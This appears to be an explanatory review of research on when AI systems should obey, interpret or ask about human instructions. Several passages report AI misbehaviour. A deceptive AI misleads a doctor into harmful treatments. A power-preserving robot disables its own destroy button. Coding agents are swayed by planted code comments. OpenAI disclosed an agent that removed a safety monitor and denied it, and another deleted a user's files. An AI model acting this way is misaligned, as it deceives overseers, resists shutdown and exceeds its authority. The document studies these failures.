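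In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she should always open it, which gets her 2 on average. Bob knows more because he learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But whenever he opens the box, he gets either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens a box that she would want shut, or the reverse, and her average when he decides is only about 1.92. Bob's information would raise her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

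Access to more options can make up for such a loss. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three kinds of box and he has access to five. Alice gets an average of 0.67 per box when she chooses, and Bob would get her 1.9. She would gain from letting him decide even if he kept 1 for himself each time. In principle, she could gain from delegating to someone who wanted to harm her, if the worst he could do to her were still better than the best she could do for herself. But a system with more options may also have some that are much worse for her than any of her own.

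These decisions each delegate one kind of problem. Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every possible problem requires far more. Once the person has learned the system's beliefs and values, she must agree with its preferences between any two actions. They doubt that such agreement is common. The person could learn from experience which problems to delegate, but they caution that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

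In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that may be fully aligned or trying to do as much harm as possible. A doctor knows that 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and treating nobody is worth 0. The doctor gives the AI a characteristic that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how many in each group need treatment.

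In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The doctor treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the overall rate the doctor already knows. The doctor treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6. Checking the AI's report against existing data therefore doesn't prevent a serious deception.

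The doctor can limit the damage by telling the AI less. If the characteristic singles out just under 20 per cent of patients, the AI can't make a plausible case for treating the rest, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which is more than 40 per cent of the population. The most the doctor can gain or lose is then about 0.2.

If the doctor gives the best case the probability that the AI is aligned and the worst case the probability that it isn't, the right choice is:

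| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Let it influence the treatment of all patients |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Let it single out just under 20 per cent of them |
| Above 1/2 | Don't use it |

These thresholds are high because a wrong treatment does only as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm were nine times the benefit, the AI would be worth using only if its chance of being misaligned were below one in ten. As with the spending limit, restricting how much the AI can affect protects the doctor without requiring anyone to judge each piece of advice.

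### How the law reads instructions

Courts have dealt with people who act on behalf of others for centuries. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyses AI systems using the common law of agency, which covers relationships such as client and lawyer. In his example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million from online retail within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the agent can't simply follow the order literally.

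American agency law requires an agent to obey lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal has given. But it also requires the agent, when interpreting those instructions, "to infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done", which can sometimes mean departing from the principal's explicit words. The agent must sometimes ask what the principal meant, although too many questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

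A human travel agent told to book "the 6.15 to Leeds" would therefore have good reason to book the evening train for a client who works all day. But an agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know, so he should probably tell her about the earlier train she hadn't noticed, the 5.50, before booking anything.

The law deals with conflicting aims through a duty of loyalty. An agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not exploit gaps in the instructions to benefit himself or a third party without consent. Kolt thinks AI agents need a similar duty, partly because users can't write instructions for every situation. He notes that private companies build the most advanced agents, and that an agent might use a customer's confidential information to create personalised marketing. The customer may not know the conflict of interest exists.

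These duties don't yet bind AI systems. An authoritative summary of American agency law, published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt uses the law only to analyse the problem, and he doubts that the usual remedies would work well on AI agents. A financial penalty may have no effect on a program, and people may be unable to monitor one that acts very quickly or in ways they don't understand. Even the duty to pass on information is hard to apply, because it depends on what the agent knows, and researchers are still working out how to tell what an AI system knows.

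## Can saying more, or asking, reduce the tradeoff?

In Milli and colleagues' model, the person can only name an action and the robot can only act. Someone who wants coffee on cold days and tea on hot ones could order drinks for months, and a robot that ignores the weather still wouldn't learn this. If she could say "tea when it's hot", and the robot understood her and had a thermometer, one sentence would be enough. The robot also can't ask about an order it doubts, though asking would often be better than obeying or overruling it.

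### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares *instructions*, which name an action as an order does, with *descriptions*, which give information about what is valuable. In its example, a guide helps tourists pick mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and being red or solid makes no difference. The three colours and three textures give nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three of them.

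The guide can see only the first of the tourist's patches, and she may say only one thing. If she gives an instruction, such as "take the spotted green one", the tourist takes that kind wherever it grows and otherwise picks at random. If she gives a description, such as "green is worth 2", the tourist uses it in every patch but knows nothing about the other features.

Which is better depends on the *horizon*, H, the number of patches in which the tourist will pick a mushroom:

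value of saying something = (1/H) × value in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × average value in later patches

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted green mushroom (worth 3), a striped green one (worth 1) and a spotted red one (worth 1). The tourist always takes whichever looks best and picks at random if there is a tie. If told "Take the spotted green one", the tourist earns 3 in this patch. If told "Green is worth 2", the tourist picks at random between the two green mushrooms and earns 2 on average. In later patches, the tourist earns an average of 0.75 with the instruction, because only a third of those patches contain a spotted green mushroom. The average is 1.29 with the description, because three-quarters of them contain something green.

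| Patches visited (H) | Instruction, value per patch | Description, value per patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.36 |

A guide who walked with the tourist to every patch could give a new instruction at each one and would never need a description. Instructions lose their value when the listener has to act alone in situations the speaker can't foresee.

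Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly perfect speaker for all 84 possible first patches and horizons from 1 to 10. At a horizon of 1, instructions yielded 1.75 per mushroom, the maximum possible. Descriptions came close, because one feature often singles out the best of only three mushrooms. Instructions had a bigger advantage when patches held five mushrooms. At longer horizons descriptions did better, and a speaker who could use either eventually used only descriptions. In one case the best statement was "green is good", although it made no difference in the tourist's current patch.

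### What people said, and how literally to take it

To see whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, choosing one of nine instructions or sixteen descriptions for each. Some tourists would visit only the current patch, while others would visit one or three more. Participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the rest.

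The researchers then calculated how well different listeners would do in later patches after hearing this advice. A literal listener takes the words at face value. The others work out which feature values would have made the advice the best thing to say, much as an inferring robot does with an order. To do this, they must know, assume or infer how far ahead the guide was looking.

| Listener | Average value in later patches |
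|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide cares only about the first patch (H = 1) | 0.83 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Infers H from the advice | 0.94 |

The last listener can infer the horizon because an instruction suggests the guide was thinking about the patch she could see, while a description suggests she was thinking further ahead. Assuming the shortest horizon did worse here than assuming the longest, although it may seem more cautious because it makes the listener generalise less.

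Compared with taking the words literally, inference raised the value of an instruction by 0.42 on average and lowered the value of a description by 0.07. The inferring listener assumed that guides would exaggerate whenever that would help, for example by calling spots worth 2 when they are worth 1. Participants mostly told the truth, so the listener discounted honest statements. A robot that infers what a person wants from her orders may therefore do better to take her descriptions of what she likes literally.

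### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is describing everything she wants at once, and she can easily leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the goal it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she tells it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. The goal doesn't mention lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

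The proposal assumes that a designer tends to write goals that work well in the setting she has in mind. She writes a particular goal with probability proportional to exp(v/β), where β is the noise level used so far and v is the true value of the behaviour that the goal would produce in that setting. Alice is again noisily rational, but she chooses a goal instead of an action.

Suppose her goal gives lava a weight of 0. No lava appears in her setting, so a weight of −10 or +10 would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the zero and has to rely on its prior beliefs.

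Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely weights for lava, and a short cut across the lava saves 2, crossing is better by 2 on average. The posterior mean robot, which Milli and colleagues proved to be the best on average, would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each step by the worst weights it still considers possible. Crossing then scores −8 and going round scores 0, so the robot goes round. This caution loses 2 on average if the robot's prior is right, and it would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

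In simulations, robots that treated the goal as evidence ended up in lava less often than robots that followed it literally, even when they had no lava detector and had to judge the ground from 50 raw measurements. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted all ground into the types Alice had thought of. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to interpret her goal through the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out what else she might have meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to handling incomplete goals, since a question about the lava could save the robot from both damage and unnecessary detours.

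### When is a question worth asking?

The robot in the off-switch game that proposed an action and waited was in effect asking a question, but one that cost the person nothing to answer. Real questions take up her time. The standard rule, from decision theory, is to ask if

(expected value of acting after the answer) − (expected value of acting now) > cost of asking

Suppose the traveller typed "Book me the 6.15 to Leeds tomorrow" and her assistant is 90 per cent sure that she means the evening train. The right ticket is worth 10 to her, and a wrong one, which she can't exchange, is worth −20. Booking the evening train now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the assistant asks and she answers correctly, she gets the right ticket, worth 10, so it should ask unless the interruption reduces that value by more than 3.

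If she could exchange a wrong ticket for a small fee, and it was still worth 8 to her, booking now would be worth 9.8 and asking the question would be worth only 0.2. The assistant is equally confident in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 95 per cent confident" can't be right for both.

Answers can also be wrong. With the ticket she can't exchange, following her answer is worth 10 − 30e if she misreads the question with probability e. At e = 0.1 this is 7, and asking adds nothing, because she is then as likely to be wrong as the assistant is. The same condition decided whether the robot in the off-switch game should wait for the human.

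A question is also useless if no answer would change what the system does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller which airline she prefers would tell the agent something about her, but only asking when she has to arrive would help it choose.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned the rule into a method for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible goal is, simulates possible answers to several questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. It then asks the question with the largest expected gain, minus the penalty for asking. If no question has a positive net gain, it acts. One test mixed a guessing game about animals, where a right answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where it was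 worth 10. The table shows average scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The right-hand column shows the best result from any simpler method, such as a confidence threshold or a fixed number of questions, after the researchers tuned it for that penalty.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
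| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The rule needed no tuning and did better at the three lower penalties for asking a question. It did worse when the penalty was high, and at the highest penalty the model would have done better to ask nothing. A perfectly calculated rule would never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model's estimates must have been wrong. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. A model that overestimates how useful each answer will be will keep incurring penalties for questions that don't help.

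### Do language-model agents ask?

Researchers measured this several times in 2026. In October, Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had rewritten a question after an unsatisfactory report. The first version had left out the scope, such as a period or a place, in 45 per cent of cases, the right technical term in 37 per cent, and the kind of answer the researcher wanted in 33 per cent. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard test sets, ran three agents on both versions, and scored every report against the original question.

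Removing all three kinds of information lowered scores by 60 to 65 per cent on the ResearchQA test set and by 26 to 53 per cent on the other two. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, an agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The citations supported the claims about as often as before, so a reader checking them would have found little sign that the report answered a different question.

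A classifier sorted the agents' responses by whether they asked the user for the missing information, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. On ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed, the percentages were:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
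| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

Agents stated assumptions more often on another test set, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in 51 per cent of cases. But no agent asked questions there more often than GPT-5.4 did on ResearchQA.

Stating an assumption lets the user spot a misunderstanding and requires no effort from her, so it seems like a reasonable compromise. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, though, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents probably noticed the worst gaps most often, and those would have led to poor reports anyway.

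The agents rarely asked clarifying questions partly because nobody told them that a user's query might be incomplete. The public version of DR Tulu also can't hold a conversation, so asking is useless there: the user can't reply and has to start again with a new query.

Agents that can ask don't always do so either. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 runs for each of three models on workplace tasks with missing information, all with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may have put a lot of effort into the wrong task.

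Failing to notice a gap explains only part of this. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when told to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when they are simply given the question. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask for clarification. Some of the agents that Wen and colleagues counted as not noticing a gap may therefore have been able to notice it.

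Telling an agent to ask questions can make a large difference. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took 750 programming problems and made each one ambiguous in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise word with a vague one, such as "organize" for "sort". They told eleven agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, and a simulated user answered from a script. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95 per cent of the missing requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 93 per cent and CodeLlama-70B only 39 per cent. Agents also differed in how much they burdened the user. GPT-5-Coder often put several questions in one message and needed 1.5 turns on average to settle a point, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one question at a time and needed 2.4.

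In a separate test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write code without asking questions. It solved 89 per cent of the clear problems and 9 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The researchers designed the ambiguous versions to be unsolvable without guessing, so the gap shows how much asking can help but not how much it usually does. Ordinary requests often leave out details that an agent can guess.

These are all older models, and newer ones may behave differently. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information, found that the same change to the software around an agent's model can help one model and hinder another.

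Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. Huang and colleagues run an agent several times with a question and several times without it, from the same point in a conversation and with the same simulated user. They take the difference in average results as the question's value to that agent. Asking gains nothing if the agent ignores the answer, and very little if it would have guessed correctly. The value therefore changes as the agent learns, and updating the estimates during training gave better results than keeping the original ones.

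This training raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a travel-planning test from 27 to 64 per cent, while the best alternative method reached 50 per cent. On another test, the model correctly judged whether a request needed a question 84 per cent of the time, up from 66. But on a third test, it dealt with every piece of missing information in only 35 per cent of tasks. The method also requires replaying the same conversation with the same user many times, which is easy with simulated users and nearly impossible with real ones.

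### Confirming orders and promising to obey

All of these systems try to find out what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one that doesn't. Their robot tries to preserve and increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. For one person, they measure power in bits:

power = log₂ (sum over possible goals of C²)

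Here C is the probability that she reaches a goal if she pursues it, reduced a little for each step of delay. Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power. Someone who can reach any of four goals, each with probability one half, has 0 bits, because squaring C gives unreliable options less weight. With several people, the measure gives more weight to those with less power.

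Such a robot has a reason to follow orders, since a person can't achieve anything with orders that have no effect. It also has a reason to check them, because she may have given one by mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the robot decides in advance how many times she must give the same order before it acts. If she contradicts herself, she starts again. The table shows C for someone who makes mistakes in 10 or 20 per cent of her responses, when each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent.

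| Times she must give the order | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal obedience) | 0.891 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.914 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.906 |

The robot should ask for one confirmation from the more careful person and two from the less careful one, who makes errors as often as the person in the original drinks example. With one confirmation, she would get the right drink 94 per cent of the time from the first day, while the inferring robot doesn't do as well until day 5. She would need about three taps on average instead of one, and the robot would never bring her anything she hadn't ordered.

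Asking a user to confirm her order works only if her mistakes in ordering and confirming are independent. Someone who taps "coffee" out of habit will probably confirm it out of habit too, and a robot that knows nothing about her goals can't point out that she usually drinks tea.

Heitzig and Potham also show that their robot would commit in advance to responding to certain orders in certain ways. This helps people because they plan around what they expect a robot to do. Suppose a woman could attend a late meeting across town if a robot car will collect her afterwards. Going is worth 10 to her if the car comes when ordered and 0 if it doesn't, and staying at home is worth 7. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the car will obey, going is worth only 6, so she stays at home. If the car commits to obeying, she goes and gets 10. She gains 3 even if the car would have obeyed anyway,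 because without the commitment she would have stayed at home.

They prove a general version for a perfectly rational person who thinks anything the robot hasn't ruled out is possible. If she doesn't care about the commitment for its own sake, the robot can do no better than to commit at the start to what it would have done anyway. In Milli and colleagues' model, the person gives the same orders however the robot behaves, so the autonomy advantage Δ leaves this benefit out. A robot that overrules her for her own good may choose better on each occasion and still leave her worse off, because she can't plan around its choices.

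A robot that promises to act on any order its user has confirmed is just as predictable as one that promises to obey literally, and it catches most of the user's slips.

The same objective also has unwelcome effects. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to pause it too often or if they depend heavily on its help. Heitzig and Potham suspect, without having analysed it formally, that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to cooperate. They have not yet tested the design in a realistic setting. They suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person has and gives those more weight, which would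 restore some of the benefits and risks of inference.

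## How literally do current language models obey, and what does it cost?

A programmer who asks a language model to fix a bug often tells it where she thinks the bug is. If she is wrong and the model does only what she says, it will edit the wrong code and leave the bug in place. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, measured how five models handle such mistakes, using 538 Python programs that solve algorithmic puzzles, each with a known bug, a correct version and a set of tests.

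Each model tried to repair every program with a correct diagnosis of the bug, with a confident but wrong diagnosis, and with no diagnosis. One program, which traces a path around a grid, crashes because it calls a function by a misspelled name. The wrong diagnosis places the bug in a different function, which handles right turns, and includes a request to change it. Qwen3-Coder made the change without fixing the misspelling, and the program passed 5 of its 99 tests.

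The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all their tests after each kind of diagnosis. The last two columns count the programs that a model repaired with one kind of diagnosis but not the other.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Repaired only with correct | Repaired only with wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% | 175 | 13 |
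| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% | 187 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% | 118 | 34 |

All five models did better with a correct diagnosis than with none. Jaiswal and colleagues write that a wrong diagnosis was worse than none, but in their chart caption they claim this only for the three open-source models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder.

Jaiswal and colleagues separately showed each model the buggy program and the wrong diagnosis, and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly said it didn't. The researchers conclude that models can recognize a wrong instruction and follow it anyway, which they call "blind obedience".

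### Were the models obeying blindly?

The models repaired between 56 and 85 per cent of the programs. A literally obedient model, making only the suggested change, should have repaired almost none, because the wrong diagnoses were meant to leave the real bug untouched. If a working program is worth 1 and a broken one 0, the models' autonomy advantage Δ on these orders was roughly 0.56 to 0.85. The true advantage may be a little lower, because some of the "wrong" diagnoses could have been right by accident.

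The models probably still lost something by trusting the diagnosis, but the paper's main statistical test can't measure how much. It counts every program that a model repaired only with the correct diagnosis as a case of blind obedience. A model may have been unable to repair some of those programs without a diagnosis, in which case the wrong one did no harm. Any model that uses advice well will also do better with good advice than with bad. A fairer test would compare each program's result with the wrong diagnosis to its result with no diagnosis.

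The wording of the prompts matters too. In the condition without a diagnosis, the prompt asked the model to review the program, identify any logical issues and check unusual cases. The appendix doesn't print the full prompt for the other two conditions, but its outline of the code puts the diagnosis where this review prompt would go, so models given a diagnosis may not have been asked to look for other bugs. The wrong diagnoses also imitated a senior developer and specified what to change and where. The models had no way to object, because the software kept only the code from their answers.

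The evidence that the models could recognise a wrong diagnosis is also incomplete. Jaiswal and colleagues do not report how the models judged correct diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored as well as one that could tell right from wrong. Even if the models could tell the difference, they did so only when asked directly. Su and Cardie found the same gap between judging and acting with ambiguous questions.

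Four of the models wrote their code without reasoning first, and GPT-5.3 Codex used a low reasoning setting. GPT-5.3 Codex lost the least from wrong diagnoses, but it was also the best at repairing programs, so the reasoning may not explain the difference. Jaiswal and colleagues argue, based on a sample of 100 programs, that more reasoning doesn't help, but the models in that test received no diagnosis. Each answer was also limited to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models often used them all up on reasoning before producing any code. We don't yet know whether a model with more room to reason would reject more wrong diagnoses. Newer models may also behave differently. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists several, including GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026.

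### How reliable must a diagnosis be?

The gains from correct diagnoses are a reason for models to trust what programmers tell them. But these diagnoses were unusually good because whoever wrote them could see the correct version of the program. A programmer who has to find the bug herself would presumably help less. Jaiswal and colleagues call the diagnoses human-generated, but they use the same phrase for later instructions that GPT-5.1 Codex wrote, so people may not have written all the diagnoses.

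Whether trust pays depends on how often the diagnosis is right. Suppose GLM-5 could repair 70 per cent of the programs without help. If a diagnosis is right with probability p, GLM-5 repairs

87p + 56(1 − p) per cent

This is more than 70 per cent if p is above about 0.45, so a programmer who is wrong half the time would still be worth listening to, but only just. With such a programmer, GLM-5 would repair about 71 per cent of the programs. A literally obedient model that carried out correct diagnoses equally well would repair about 43 per cent, and a model that followed the correct diagnoses and ignored the wrong ones would repair about 78 per cent. On these assumptions, GLM-5 gets most of the possible gain over literal obedience and loses about 7 points by trusting wrong diagnoses.

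### Does the damage last?

Jaiswal and colleagues next gave a model up to five more tries at the programs it had failed to repair without a diagnosis, showing it a failing test each time. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two tries.

They then took the programs that had failed more tests after the wrong diagnosis than before it. For each one, the model received up to five more wrong instructions, each with a failing test. GPT-5.1 Codex wrote these instructions from the code, without seeing test results. The models did not become more likely to pass every test as the failures accumulated. Finally, the models tried to repair the remaining programs without outside instructions. Most were still broken after five tries, and Jaiswal and colleagues call the damage irrecoverable.

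Their scoring overstates the obedience. A program counted as a case of sustained obedience if it still failed any test after the fifth wrong instruction, or if the model ran out of tokens. In one such case, Qwen3-Coder ignored an instruction to change the range of a loop, then ignored the next instruction too. Earlier, it had followed a "wrong" instruction to delete a faulty special rule, which raised the number of tests passed from 25 to 90 out of 103.

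The low recovery rate at the end may also come from how the researchers selected the programs. By then, a model had usually failed on the same program six times, so the remaining programs were probably harder than those in the first set of repeated attempts. Comparing the two recovery rates therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the damaged code. In ordinary work, a programmer who noticed the damage could go back to a saved version, losing the time spent on the failed repairs. The larger danger is that she has no good tests and doesn't notice the damage.

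### Instructions that conflict with a model's training

A programmer with a wrong diagnosis still wants a working program, which is what the model is trying to produce. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which an explicit instruction goes against values the model learned in training, such as privacy and security.

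They gave coding agents a standing instruction and then twelve programming tasks in random order. The instruction always favoured one of two values:

- *Usefulness or privacy:* send raw user records to a data system, or anonymise them all.
- *Convenience or security:* write passwords directly into the code, or keep them out of it.
- *Efficiency or security:* rely on a stored login check, or check again before each sensitive operation.

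In half of the experiments, Saebo and colleagues added comments to the code to encourage the agent to break the instruction. The comments ranged from a friendly tip by another developer to a notice about a privacy audit. The researchers ran each version ten times with each of three models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They used a pattern-matching program to detect violations in the code.

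When told to send raw records, GPT-5 mini complied if no comments opposed the instruction and almost never complied if comments did. When it was told to put efficiency first and comments favoured security, its violation rate reached 100 per cent by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction without pressure, but it gave way to comments favouring privacy and, in the password experiment, to comments favouring security. Neither model moved much away from privacy or security.

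The pattern had exceptions. Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke the efficiency instruction, even under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy when comments argued for more useful data, and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. In the password experiment, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience instruction increasingly often without pressure. A second check, in which another language model looked for deliberate violations, didn't confirm that these were deliberate, so the agents may have lost track of the instruction.

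GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 behaved rather like the café robot that knows most customers prefer coffee and so brings coffee to a new customer who orders tea. Most companies want their data kept private, so an agent that strongly expects this needs little further evidence to set aside a contrary instruction. Some of the comments were also reasonable evidence. A notice that bans raw records with immediate effect could reflect a real policy change made after the standing instruction.

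But an agent that acts on such comments is easy to manipulate. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can add a comment to the code could invent a security concern and stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. Their experiments used small programs and somewhat contrived choices, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work. The experiments also showed that an agent can comply with its first few tasks and disobey later, which a short test would miss.

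### Doing more than the user asked

An order in Milli and colleagues' model specifies a single action, but someone who gives an AI agent a job usually specifies a result and leaves the agent to choose many actions to reach it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant follows the words but does far more than the user meant to authorise. Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting agent made the same kind of mistake. If we score the whole job as one order, the obedience rate is 100 per cent in both cases.

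An agent can also exceed its authority by removing a restriction. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). This behavior doesn't fit the formal model, in which a robot disobeys only to help the person and so has nothing to gain by hiding its disobedience. A false denial also keeps people from correcting what the agent did.

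Restricting agents to the literal wording of a request would not solve the problem, because a request like "clean up my desktop" doesn't specify which files matter. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes models that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two relevant rules added in the version of the Spec that OpenAI published in October 2026. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. The same version lets users override OpenAI's general rule on controlling side effects, which previously had the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz regrets that change, but there is a case for it,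 since a user who really wants an empty desktop should be able to say so.

### What developers tell models to do

Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to look beyond the literal wording of a request. Anthropic's constitution also says Claude should voice any concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed, then try to fix it that way. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists mainly of principles and rules for action.

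OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent one of the five values around which it organised its new Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand people's intentions because instructions don't cover every situation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec rejects following instructions only literally, because a model that does so is of little use in cases its users did not foresee. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this puts the model's judgement in place of the user's.

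OpenAI's solution is to let the model advise users but not decide for them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings if it can, and ask the user if it needs to.

The rules also set out whose instructions count. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's rules came first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Text that a model reads in a file or receives from a tool had no authority by default, so the comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiments would not have counted as orders. But the highest-level rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. An agent that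 reads a warning about a privacy violation therefore has good reason to raise it with the user, even though the warning doesn't count as an order.

Under the 2025 rules, a model could also set aside an instruction that seemed mistaken. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false premises. The programmer who wrongly blames the function for turning right is relying on a false premise. She wants her program to work, so a model that follows the spirit of her request should correct the misspelled name, leave the other function alone and tell her why.

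This differs from the case in Anthropic's constitution, where the user has a preference about how to fix the bug. If her method is clumsy but works, the model can object and then use it, but using a method based on a mistaken diagnosis would leave her program broken. A model may have difficulty distinguishing a preference from a mistake, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. Constantin notes that OpenAI also acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

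### How these rules differ from the formal advice

Milli and colleagues advise designers to err towards obedience because a robot's model of a person may leave out something she cares about. OpenAI's rules often lead to similar behaviour, but their rationale is that people should make their own decisions. This difference matters most when a system understands its user well.

In the drinks example, a person orders tea for two days and then orders coffee, but the inferring robot brings her tea. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz, though, this history should not override the details of a request. A robot following this rule would bring coffee, perhaps after pointing out that she usually has tea.

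If the robot says nothing, it gives up the inferring robot's advantage, which approaches 20 percentage points as her orders accumulate. The inferring robot obeys less as it learns, but OpenAI's rule doesn't relax in this way, because a better prediction doesn't replace her own choice. Giving up the extra accuracy makes sense if she values control enough. A warning can also recover much of the loss by helping her notice a slip and correct it herself.

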